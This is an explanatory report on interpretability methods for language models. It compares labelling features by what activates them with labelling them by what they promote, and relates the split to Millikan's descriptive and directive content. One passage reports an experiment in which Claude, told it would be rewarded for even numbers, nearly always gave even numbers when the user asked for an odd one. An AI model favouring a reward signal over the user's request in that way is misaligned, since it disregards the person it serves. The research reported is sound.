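# Describing a Learned Feature by What Activates It or by What It Promotes, and Whether Either Shows That It Describes or Directs

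## Features, signals and the two kinds of content

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. In much of their work on language models, they break the network's internal activity into small units called features and give each a short description. An input-centric description names the inputs that activate the feature, while an output-centric description names what the feature promotes once it is active, either in the model's output or in its later computation. For many features, the two descriptions do not match.

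The mismatch between what activates a feature and what it promotes relates to an older distinction in philosophy, between representations whose job is to match the world and representations whose job is to get something done. Anyone who wants to know whether a network has goals is looking for the second kind. Output-centric descriptions may help identify it, and a gap between the two descriptions may be a sign that a feature directs as well as describes. Both possibilities depend on how researchers arrive at each description and on what gives an internal state its content.

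### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a list of numbers representing the token. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, and feed-forward (MLP) layers work on one position at a time.

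After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by its output matrix, also known as the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Write $E$ for the output matrix, $x$ for the residual stream and $o$ for whatever some layer adds to it. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so

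$$E(x + o) = Ex + Eo.$$

A researcher can therefore take any vector that a layer writes, multiply it by the output matrix alone, and list the tokens whose scores it directly raises. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. The equation omits a normalisation step that most models apply before the output matrix. It also covers only the vector's direct effect on the output, and later layers may use the vector in ways that have a quite different effect.

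A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the network's activations, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies tools from the philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model and for a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a photograph. Philosophers call the internal state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. In this report, a feature is always the vehicle, and the dispute is about its content. A reader commenting on the essay points out another ambiguity, which is that researchers find some features by their local statistics and others by their impact on the whole computation.

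Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now take many of their features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features. Its encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from those activations:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i a_i d_i + c.$$

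ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and other SAE designs use other cut-offs. Training pushes the SAE to reproduce $x$ closely while keeping nearly all the $a_i$ at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector $w_i$, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which determines what its activation contributes to the rebuilt vector. Most designs don't require the two vectors to point the same way. The SAE is a separate tool that researchers use to study the model, which runs without it.

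Steering is the most direct test of what a feature does. The researcher raises or lowers the feature's activation, lets the model continue an open-ended prompt such as "I think", and reads the output. With an SAE feature, this usually means clamping $a_i$ to some high value, whatever the input. Because steering intervenes on the running model, it captures indirect effects missed by vocabulary projection, which is only a calculation on the weights.

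### One feature, two labels

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When active, the feature amplifies the concept of war. This report will use this example more than any other.

The feature promotes "war" in business and social settings, where English has the phrases "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Describing it this way requires knowing both what activates it and what it promotes. "Competitive business situations" is a fair label for what activates it, but gives no hint that steering the feature upward would fill the text with war. Somebody who knew only what it promotes would label it "war" and wrongly look for it in passages about battles.

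*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a plain-language version of the same work, adds an example from Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The inputs that most activate one SAE feature in layer 19 include "Inauguration", "Election", "funeral" and "opening". The tokens most associated with its output are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". A label based on the inputs would be "events", while one based on the outputs would be "units of time". The feature seems to contribute to phrases such as "election year".

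Two examples prove little about features in general, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues also measured, over thousands of features, how well descriptions of what activates a feature predict what it promotes, and vice versa. The examples do show that two labels for a feature can differ without either being wrong. Both labels for the business feature are accurate but incomplete.

### Receptive fields, projective fields, keys and values

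The idea that a unit's inputs do not establish its function is older than language models. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in the cat's visual cortex respond better to oriented bars and edges than to spots of light. Neuroscientists generally concluded that these cells detect object boundaries. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) doubted this in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*. They noted that boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in visual cortex prefer bars and edges, and that the same cells also respond, less strongly, to texture and gradual changes of light. They suggested that these weaker responses might also carry information.

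Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) could test this idea in an artificial network, because the designer of such a network knows its task. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, they trained a network to work out the curvature of simple geometrical surfaces from shaded images. Its units developed receptive fields (the patterns of input that drive a unit) surprisingly like those of the supposed edge and bar detectors in real cortex. Nobody had previously associated such receptive fields with shading. An experimenter who recorded from these units without knowing the task would very likely have labelled them edge detectors and missed what they were for. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one must also consider a unit's connections to later stages of processing, which they named its projective field.

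The experiment shows that the same receptive field is compatible with more than one function, so a cell's response to edges does not show that the cell is there to detect them. The experiment does not show that real cortical cells compute curvature.

Transformers have a version of this split built into their weights. A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function $f$ between them, and one can write its output as a sum over its neurons:

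$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value. The better the residual stream matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds. The key therefore corresponds to the receptive field. The value is only the start of the projective field, because it determines what the neuron writes but not how later layers use it.

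They examined both halves in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For the keys, they sampled ten neurons from each layer and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, the patterns mostly concerned topic or meaning, such as television shows or the end of a time range.

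Geva and colleagues multiplied each value $v_i$ by the output matrix, took the top token, and checked whether it matched the next token in the text that most activated the corresponding key. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 upward the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary.

That 3.5% is thousands of times better than chance, but it also means failure in more than nineteen cases out of twenty. The test is strict, since it requires the exact token that follows one particular fragment. Geva and colleagues also suggest that the lower layers may not share a coordinate system with the output matrix, in which case projection is a poor measure of what those layers write. Even with a perfect match, the key and the value would need different descriptions, because the value holds a continuation of the text that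 the key matches. In one of their examples, the key matches text about a period of time that ends in "a", and the value puts most of its weight on "while". Neurons of this kind are useful in a network trained to predict the next token, and the business feature looks similar to them.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, asked a looser question of the values: do the tokens at the top of the list have anything in common? The amount that neuron $i$ adds to the score of token $w$ is

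$$m_i \,(e_w \cdot v_i),$$

where $m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$ is the neuron's activation and $e_w$ is the row of the output matrix for $w$. The second factor never changes with the input, so it gives each value a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary. The first factor changes with every input but is the same for all tokens. The key, in other words, controls how hard the neuron pushes and the value controls which tokens it pushes.

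Annotators looked at the 30 top-ranked tokens of each sampled value. In the Wikipedia model, they could fit 55.1% of these tokens to some concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 value ranked "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi" near the top. The annotators could not fit most of GPT-2's tokens to any concept, but they worked without context, and Geva and colleagues think they missed patterns. The evidence that the values affect the model's output is stronger. When the researchers increased the weight of ten chosen neurons in GPT-2, the toxicity of its text fell by almost half.

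*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the terms "key" and "value" in the same sense, and compares these built-in features with those from SAEs. The comparison is natural because an SAE's decoder also outputs a sum of fixed vectors, each weighted by an activation.

### Content that describes and content that directs

So far, "what the feature promotes" has meant only the feature's effects. A stone that falls in a pond causes ripples, but it doesn't instruct the water. An effect must meet some further condition to count as carrying out what a representation directs.

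In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), the philosopher Ruth Millikan introduces that idea with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, a grocery list that one can use either to say what to buy or to record what one has bought. Suppose the list includes eggs and the bag has none. A shopper using it as a shopping list should go back for eggs, because the bag's contents need correcting, whereas one using it as an inventory should cross eggs out, because the list needs correcting. The shopping list has imperative content, which specifies what to do and may or may not come to be satisfied. The inventory has indicative content, which is true or false. (Millikan's own terms are "directive" and "descriptive".) The same written list can be either kind, depending on how somebody uses it.

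Millikan also defines the two kinds of content by how a representation is used. A representation is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about the condition it represents. It is descriptive if it must be true for those mechanisms to do their own jobs when it guides them in the normal way. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the closet will help someone stay dry only if one is there. "Function" here means, very roughly, the past effects that explain why things of that type have persisted. Rival theories of content would replace this notion with another.

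She thinks some representations describe and direct at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. Her simplest case is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks over to eat, so it is directive, with a content like "come here now and eat!" It can do that properly only if there is food where the hen is, so it is also descriptive, with a content like "here's food now".

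The call is a single representation that both describes and directs, rather than a description joined to a command. Millikan assumes, plausibly, that it leads the chick directly to walk over, without the chick first forming a belief about where the food is, consulting a desire to eat, and working out that it should go. An animal has to combine pure descriptions with goals, and pure directives with facts, before it can use them, so both require some capacity for inference. A pushmi-pullyu representation requires none, which is why Millikan regards it as the more primitive kind. She suspects that human intentions are a sophisticated example. In an intention the two contents coincide, since an intention to leave at noon both directs the leaving and records, for use in other plans, that one will have left.

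The hen and her chicks also illustrate a general model with a sender, a signal and a receiver. The sender has access to some state of the world and produces a signal that varies with it. The receiver acts based only on the signal. In a transformer, the earlier layers correspond to the sender, the feature's activation to the signal, and the later layers to the receiver, or consumer, meaning whatever part of the system reads a representation and acts on it. An input-centric description then covers the sender's half of the model, and an output-centric description covers the receiver's. The fit is imperfect because a later layer reads the whole residual stream, so it rarely receives one signal in isolation.

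If a model has a goal, it should be among the states that direct, but the usual catalogue of features may hide it from someone searching for it. In the plain-language account of the Gur-Arieh work, a hypothetical feature is activated by dangerous requests, such as a request for help with building a bomb, and promotes refusal. Labelled by its inputs, this feature would be called "dangerous requests" and would seem to describe the request rather than direct the response. The same would happen to any directive state, since something has to activate it and the label would name that trigger.

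Switching to output-centric labels does not obviously solve the problem, because every feature that does anything promotes something. When the business feature raises the score of "war" after "bidding", one could equally call that an instruction to write "war" or a forecast that "war" comes next. Because the system's output is just a set of probabilities for the next token, it takes some argument to say how the two would differ.

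## Describing a feature by what activates it

Researchers label most features by running the model over a large body of text, collecting passages that activate each feature, and looking for what those passages have in common. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for these patterns. A large SAE has far too many features for people to do this, so a language model now reads the passages and writes the label.

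Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) started this approach at OpenAI with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then help score the labels. In a summary published under the same title, OpenAI reported that most of the 307,200 labels scored poorly, although more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Researchers have since changed nearly every part of the method but have mostly kept its premise that a good label lets someone predict when the feature will be active.

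### From corpus to label

A typical later version is the open-source pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It labels SAE features instead of neurons, in four steps:

1. Run the model over a corpus. They used 10 million tokens, cut into chunks of 256, and recorded every feature's activation at every token.
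2. Choose examples. For each feature, they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature was active somewhere.
3. Write the label. They showed the excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description.
4. Score the label. Another language model receives the label and some new excerpts, and has to work out from the label alone where the feature is active.

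The choice of examples strongly affects the label. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through the model and showed GPT-4 only the 20 that activated the neuron most, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). Paulo and colleagues compared this approach with sampling from the whole range of activations. Labels based on the top examples were concise and specific but missed many weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range scored better on average, though some were so broad that they were barely informative. For the business feature, the top passages alone might produce the label "hostile takeovers", while the whole range might produce "companies".

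The excerpts are also only 32 tokens long. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that track something over a long passage, because an excerpt may not contain what the feature responds to.

### What the scores reward

Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation. A language model reads the label and an excerpt, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the true ones $a_t$:

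$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the feature's actual activations scores about 0. Most features are inactive on most text, so a random sample of excerpts would contain few activations to predict. Researchers therefore usually mix excerpts that strongly activate the feature with random ones.

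Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a label as a classifier. In their detection test, the scoring model uses the label to identify which of a set of whole excerpts activate the feature. It has to reject the excerpts that leave the feature inactive, but it doesn't have to find the right token in the others.

An invented example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the", but only in legal contracts. The test set has ten excerpts of 20 tokens each, five from contracts and five from elsewhere, and every excerpt contains "the" twice. The feature's activation is 10 on each "the" in a contract and 0 on every other token. The label "the word 'the'" is too broad for this feature.

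In simulation, the scoring model predicts an activation of 10 on all 20 occurrences of "the". It is right about the ten in contracts and the 180 remaining tokens but wrong about the other ten occurrences, so the correlation is 0.69. With only the contract excerpts, the correlation would have been 1. In detection, every excerpt contains "the", so the scoring model classifies all ten as activating and gets five right, which is no better than chance. Simulation gives the label credit for identifying the right tokens within contracts, while detection tests whether it distinguishes contracts from other text, which it does not.

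A score of 0.69 would also look very good. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL had an average simulation score of 0.147 with mixed excerpts.

Detection would miss an overly broad label if the word it named were rare. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, discusses a feature that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but randomly chosen excerpts seldom contain "stop", so the scoring model has few chances to make a mistake. A harder test would use passages that activate similar features. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, since it leaves out "stop" after "won't". The broad label has low precision, meaning that many passages that fit it don't activate the feature. The narrow label has low recall, meaning that many passages that activate the feature don't fit it.

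A further test, called fuzzing, marks some of the tokens in each excerpt and asks the scoring model whether those tokens activate the feature. The label "the word 'the'" would score well here, because the wrong marks fall on random tokens. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using fuzzing to check the tokens together with detection to check the context. Each costs less than a fifth as much as simulation, which makes it affordable to test a label on weak activations as well as strong ones. But in *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 CVPR paper, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues object that researchers who pay people to judge labels typically show them only the inputs that activate the feature most.

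### Labels that depend on the corpus

All these scores compare a label with activations on a particular body of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the choice of text can matter. They fed sentences from several sources to BERT, an early Google language model, and looked at those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top ones were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

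Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern and been confident in their label. Bolukbasi and colleagues then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators looked at each set of ten top-activating sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% for sets of random sentences. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four sources of text.

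They also tested random directions in BERT's activation space, which we have no reason to regard as units of meaning. Both annotators found patterns for 82% of them. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for anything in particular.

This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster and resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything. A different corpus fills a different region of the space, so a different cluster lies furthest along the same direction. Some directions did track a concept, either throughout the space or only within one corpus, but a reader can't tell them from a list of ten top sentences, because a cluster that happens to lie far out can produce a similar list.

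BERT's neurons are not SAE features, and sampling from the whole range of activations would probably show that some of these labels are wrong. But even for SAE features sampled this way, the descriptions would depend on the corpus, and a feature may not activate on a given corpus at all, in which case researchers call it dead. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features per layer, and 15% of them never activated on the 10 million tokens. When they lengthened the chunks of text from 256 tokens to 1,024, only 5% remained inactive. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%, even with the short chunks. Most of the features that had seemed dead therefore do activate on the right text, which an output-centric description can sometimes help to find.

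### Features that respond to several things

A single label also describes a feature poorly when the feature responds to unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives each feature five labels. The method takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model label each cluster. If the five labels are very similar, the feature probably responds to one thing. One neuron that earlier researchers had thought might respond to a single concept turned out to respond to several.

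To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared them with 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the feature more than a random one, so 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the labels from Bills and colleagues averaged 0.64. PRISM gives each neuron five labels. The best of the five averaged 0.85, but the average over all five was only 0.65, so much of the gain may come from having five attempts instead of one.

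The method did worse on SAE features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Even the best of the five labels averaged 0.54, compared with 0.62 for the single labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features. The average over all five was 0.43, which is below chance. Since the method always makes five clusters, it may split what should be a single pattern.

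A feature with unrelated inputs may still have a single role. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that was active on a dense mixture of function words and punctuation marks. The language model labeling the feature could find nothing that these tokens had in common. The feature promoted "her", "she", "herself" and similar tokens, and given that list, the language model produced a sensible label. Dividing the inputs into five clusters would not have helped much.

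### Do labelled neurons affect the concept?

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the labels don't describe a neuron's effects. For example, "periods" would be an accurate label for a neuron that is active on periods, whether the neuron helps the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the OpenAI labels against both the neurons' activations and their effects. For the first test, on activations, they chose 300 neurons at random from those with labels scoring at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted it, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron became active. They also collected text that did activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50.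 A neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

These labels scored in about the top 0.6% of the set. Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the same weakness that keeps the "stop" label from being penalized. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Simulation used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The random ones will almost never contain "2001", so the wrong half of the label doesn't lower its score.

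Their second test was causal, and Huang and colleagues explain it with a hypothetical example. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. A researcher runs it on this prompt again, but gives one neuron the value it takes on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, and the later layers rely on it, the model should now answer 2001. In general, let $b$ be the prompt, $s$ the other prompt, $z$ the value of neuron $a$ on $s$, and $\tau$ the model's answer. The neuron passes if

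$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big),$$

where $M_{a \leftarrow z}$ is the model with that one value replaced.

A concept may depend on many neurons at once, so they also replaced the values of whole groups of neurons. They tested GPT-2 XL on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses, times and places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. In each layer, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had given them the relevant label, then replaced the values of a growing share, starting from the top. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons and with neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test prompts.

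On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their labels worked no better than editing random ones. The exception was numbers, where neurons chosen by label did better than random ones but much worse than those chosen by tracking. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

This result is easy to overstate. The neurons chosen by tracking were also chosen entirely by what activated them, and they had strong effects. In the first layer, the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So activations did contain information about which neurons mattered, at least when Huang and colleagues measured them on the same kind of prompt as the task, but the short English labels had lost most of that information. Single neurons may also be the wrong unit, as Huang and colleagues suggest, and their results come from one model that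 was already old in 2023.

Paulo and colleagues studied the causal question for SAE features with a different test. They wrote a second set of labels for features in Gemma 2 9B, based on how the model's text changed when they intervened on each feature, and scored how well the changed text supported the label. Features whose input labels did badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better with the second set, which suggests that some features look meaningless only because researchers have labelled them by their inputs rather than their effects. The larger comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that output-centric labels were better for predicting effects.

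In one example from Paulo and colleagues, activating a feature makes the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. One can still describe them as passages where a word about reputation is likely to come next. Such an input-centric label is accurate only because it mentions the output.

### Decoding activations into words

A method from 2026 has a language model describe an activation directly, without comparing example passages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer $V$, receives a residual stream vector $h$ and writes a few paragraphs of text $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training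 reduces the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - R(z)\big\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

If the reconstructor can rebuild most of the vector from the text, the text must contain much of the vector's information. After training, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

This formula rewards the verbalizer for mentioning anything that helps to rebuild the vector, whether it is in the prompt or in what the model is about to write. The preparation for training, however, favours the input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with plain copies of the model, training was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first taught it to summarise the text leading up to the chosen token. After full training, it still sometimes quotes that text word for word, and it also makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source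 that the passage never mentioned. Its broad claims about a passage's theme were right more often than its specific ones.

The descriptions can still include what the model is going to do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout that text, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. In about half the attempts, the new line ended in a word such as "mouse" or "house".

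In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that the model would be rewarded for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the verbalizer's text to mention a penalty for even numbers and made a steering vector in the same way. Steering with this vector made the model give odd numbers much more often. The text they edited described something in the prompt, yet the edit changed the answer. A decoded description can therefore mix what the model has read with what it is about to do, and its wording may not show which is which.

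The verbalizer describes a whole activation vector at one position in a text, whereas a label has to describe one feature wherever it occurs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave the verbalizer an SAE feature's vector in place of an activation. It sometimes wrote a reasonable label, but they call the attempt "super unscientific" and say they have no idea why it works when it does. The verbalizer was trained on activations, and a single feature's vector is a different kind of object. They also tried the reverse, giving the reconstructor an existing label and comparing its output with the feature's vector, and the match was almost always very poor.

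Researchers can produce these labels without example passages, but they still judge them in an input-centric way. Lin and Chanin counted a label as reasonable when it matched either the texts that most activated the feature or the label that the usual pipeline had already given it. If the verbalizer had labeled the business feature "war", the label would have failed that check.

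## Describing a feature by what it promotes

An output-centric description is based on what the feature writes into the residual stream, so it doesn't require searching a corpus for passages that activate the feature. For the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labels based on top-activating text take about 140 times as much computation as one of their two output-centric methods and about 400 times as much as the other, even with a fairly small sample of 25,000 passages.

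Output-centric methods differ mainly in how much of the model's later computation they take into account. Vocabulary projection leaves all of it out.

### Straight to the vocabulary

For vocabulary projection, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compute

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f),$$

where $v_f$ is the feature's vector, $W_U$ is the output matrix (the $E$ of the earlier equations), and LayerNorm is the normalisation step that those equations left out. The researchers give the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to a language model, GPT-4o mini, which writes the label.

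A toy model shows the arithmetic. Its residual stream has only two numbers, and its vocabulary has three words, with these rows in the output matrix:

| Word | Row |
|---|---|
| war | (2, 0) |
| peace | (−1, 1) |
| tea | (0, 2) |

Suppose a feature has the vector $v = (1, 0)$. Ignoring normalisation, each word's score is the dot product of its row with $v$, which gives 2 for "war", −1 for "peace" and 0 for "tea". The feature promotes "war" and suppresses "peace".

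The language model that writes the label receives both ends of the list, and for simplicity Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose not to distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it. The toy feature could therefore get the label "war and peace", even though it promotes one word and suppresses the other.

An SAE feature has two vectors that one could project, the encoder vector and the decoder vector. The decoder vector is the natural choice because it is what the feature adds to the model's activations. It also generally gave better labels when Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried both. On 64 features from Llama-3.1 8B, for example, 27% of the decoder labels passed their test, compared with 14% of the encoder labels, with wide margins of error. But the test measured how well a label predicted the feature's inputs, so it doesn't show which vector better describes the feature's effects.

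The toy model also shows what projection can miss. Suppose the layers between the feature and the output have the combined effect of swapping the two numbers:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jv = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores are now 0 for "war", 1 for "peace" and 2 for "tea", so "tea" has replaced "war" as the top word and "peace" has moved from last place to second. The feature's vector hasn't changed, so vocabulary projection would still give "war".

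In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the vector forward unchanged, so $J$ would be the identity matrix plus whatever the later layers contribute. Projection is a reasonable approximation near the end of the model, where few layers remain, but is much less reliable near the beginning. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked labels against text generated by a steered model, the labels from vocabulary projection did worst in the early layers and gradually improved with depth.

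Projection would fail to describe some features at any depth. For instance, a feature that tracks a token's position in the text may have no natural description in words, in which case its top tokens would be uninformative. Every method that ends in a list of tokens has the same problem.

### Turning the feature up

TokenChange, the other method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, takes in the later layers by running them. The researcher passes some random prompts through the model and records the logits at every position. The next step is to clamp the feature's activation to a chosen value $m$, run the same prompts again and average the change in each token's logit:

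$$\Delta_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p,\,t}\Big[\ell_w(p,t \mid a_f = m) - \ell_w(p,t)\Big].$$

Here $\ell_w(p,t)$ is the logit of token $w$ at position $t$ of prompt $p$, $a_f$ is the feature's activation, and $N$ is the number of positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used 32 prompts of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They gave the 20 tokens at each end of the resulting list to the language model that writes the labels.

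In the toy model, TokenChange would find "tea" without knowledge of $J$. It is also a causal test, because it changes the feature and measures the effect.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that the two methods often produced similar descriptions, so they left TokenChange out of a manual comparison. Perhaps many features affect the output mainly through the direct path. But they didn't measure how similar the descriptions were, and two different lists of tokens can get similar short labels.

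The main difficulty is choosing $m$, because a value that is too low makes the effect hard to detect and one that is too high puts the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. In their separate steering tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose values that shifted the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. When they allowed a larger shift, the text became more degenerate.

Setting a feature to a high value can also give it effects it never normally has. Suppose a later neuron promotes "tea", but only when the feature's activation exceeds 5, and the activation never exceeds 3 on ordinary text. With $m = 10$, TokenChange would list "tea" among the tokens the feature promotes. The causal effect would be real, but it would play no part in how the model processes ordinary text.

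Random prompts cause a similar problem. Few of 32 random prompts will contain "trade" or "bidding" in the sense that matters for the business feature, so TokenChange would mostly measure the effect of activating this feature in unrelated text, such as a recipe or a court judgment. The method will still find "war" if the feature raises it everywhere, but the average will understate the effect if the feature raises it mainly in combination with something else in the text. One could use prompts that activate the feature instead, but searching a corpus for them would lose much of the saving in computation.

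### The Jacobian lens

A derivative needs no clamping value because it measures the effect of a very small change from the model's ordinary state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built a method on this idea, which they named the Jacobian lens and tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to this vector alters the final-layer residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. The matrix of derivatives that relates the two is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it:

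$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over the starting position $t$, the affected position $t'$, and a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. (In practice they stop one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.) This gives one matrix per layer, and the readout for a vector $h$ is

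$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big).$$

To describe an SAE feature, one replaces $h$ with the feature's decoder vector and reads off the top tokens. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to vocabulary projection. In the toy model, $J_\ell$ would be the matrix that swaps the two numbers, and the top word would be "tea".

The average is there because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things. Imagine a vector that represents France. When the prompt is "the capital of France is", later layers use the vector to raise "Paris". When it is "most people in France speak", they use it to raise "French". Across a wide range of text, the vector may also make the model somewhat more likely to mention France, now or later. One can write the Jacobian for prompt $p$ as

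$$J_p = J_\ell + C_p,$$

where $C_p$ is whatever is peculiar to that prompt. An effect that occurs on only a few of the thousand prompts almost disappears from $J_\ell$ and ends up in $C_p$, while one that recurs on most of them stays in $J_\ell$. What remains is a standing disposition to make the model say certain words. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, writing in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), call this averaging "the conceptual heart of the method".

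A model can be disposed to use a word without using it immediately. Each token has a lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that on average promotes that token. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that they might inject a thought into its activations, then added the lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model answered "lightning" when it reported what it had detected, but the injection did not make it write the word earlier in its reply. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in a majority of trials. A label based on the Jacobian lens is therefore best understood as a word the model is disposed to use when the context calls for it.

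### Does the lens find what the model uses?

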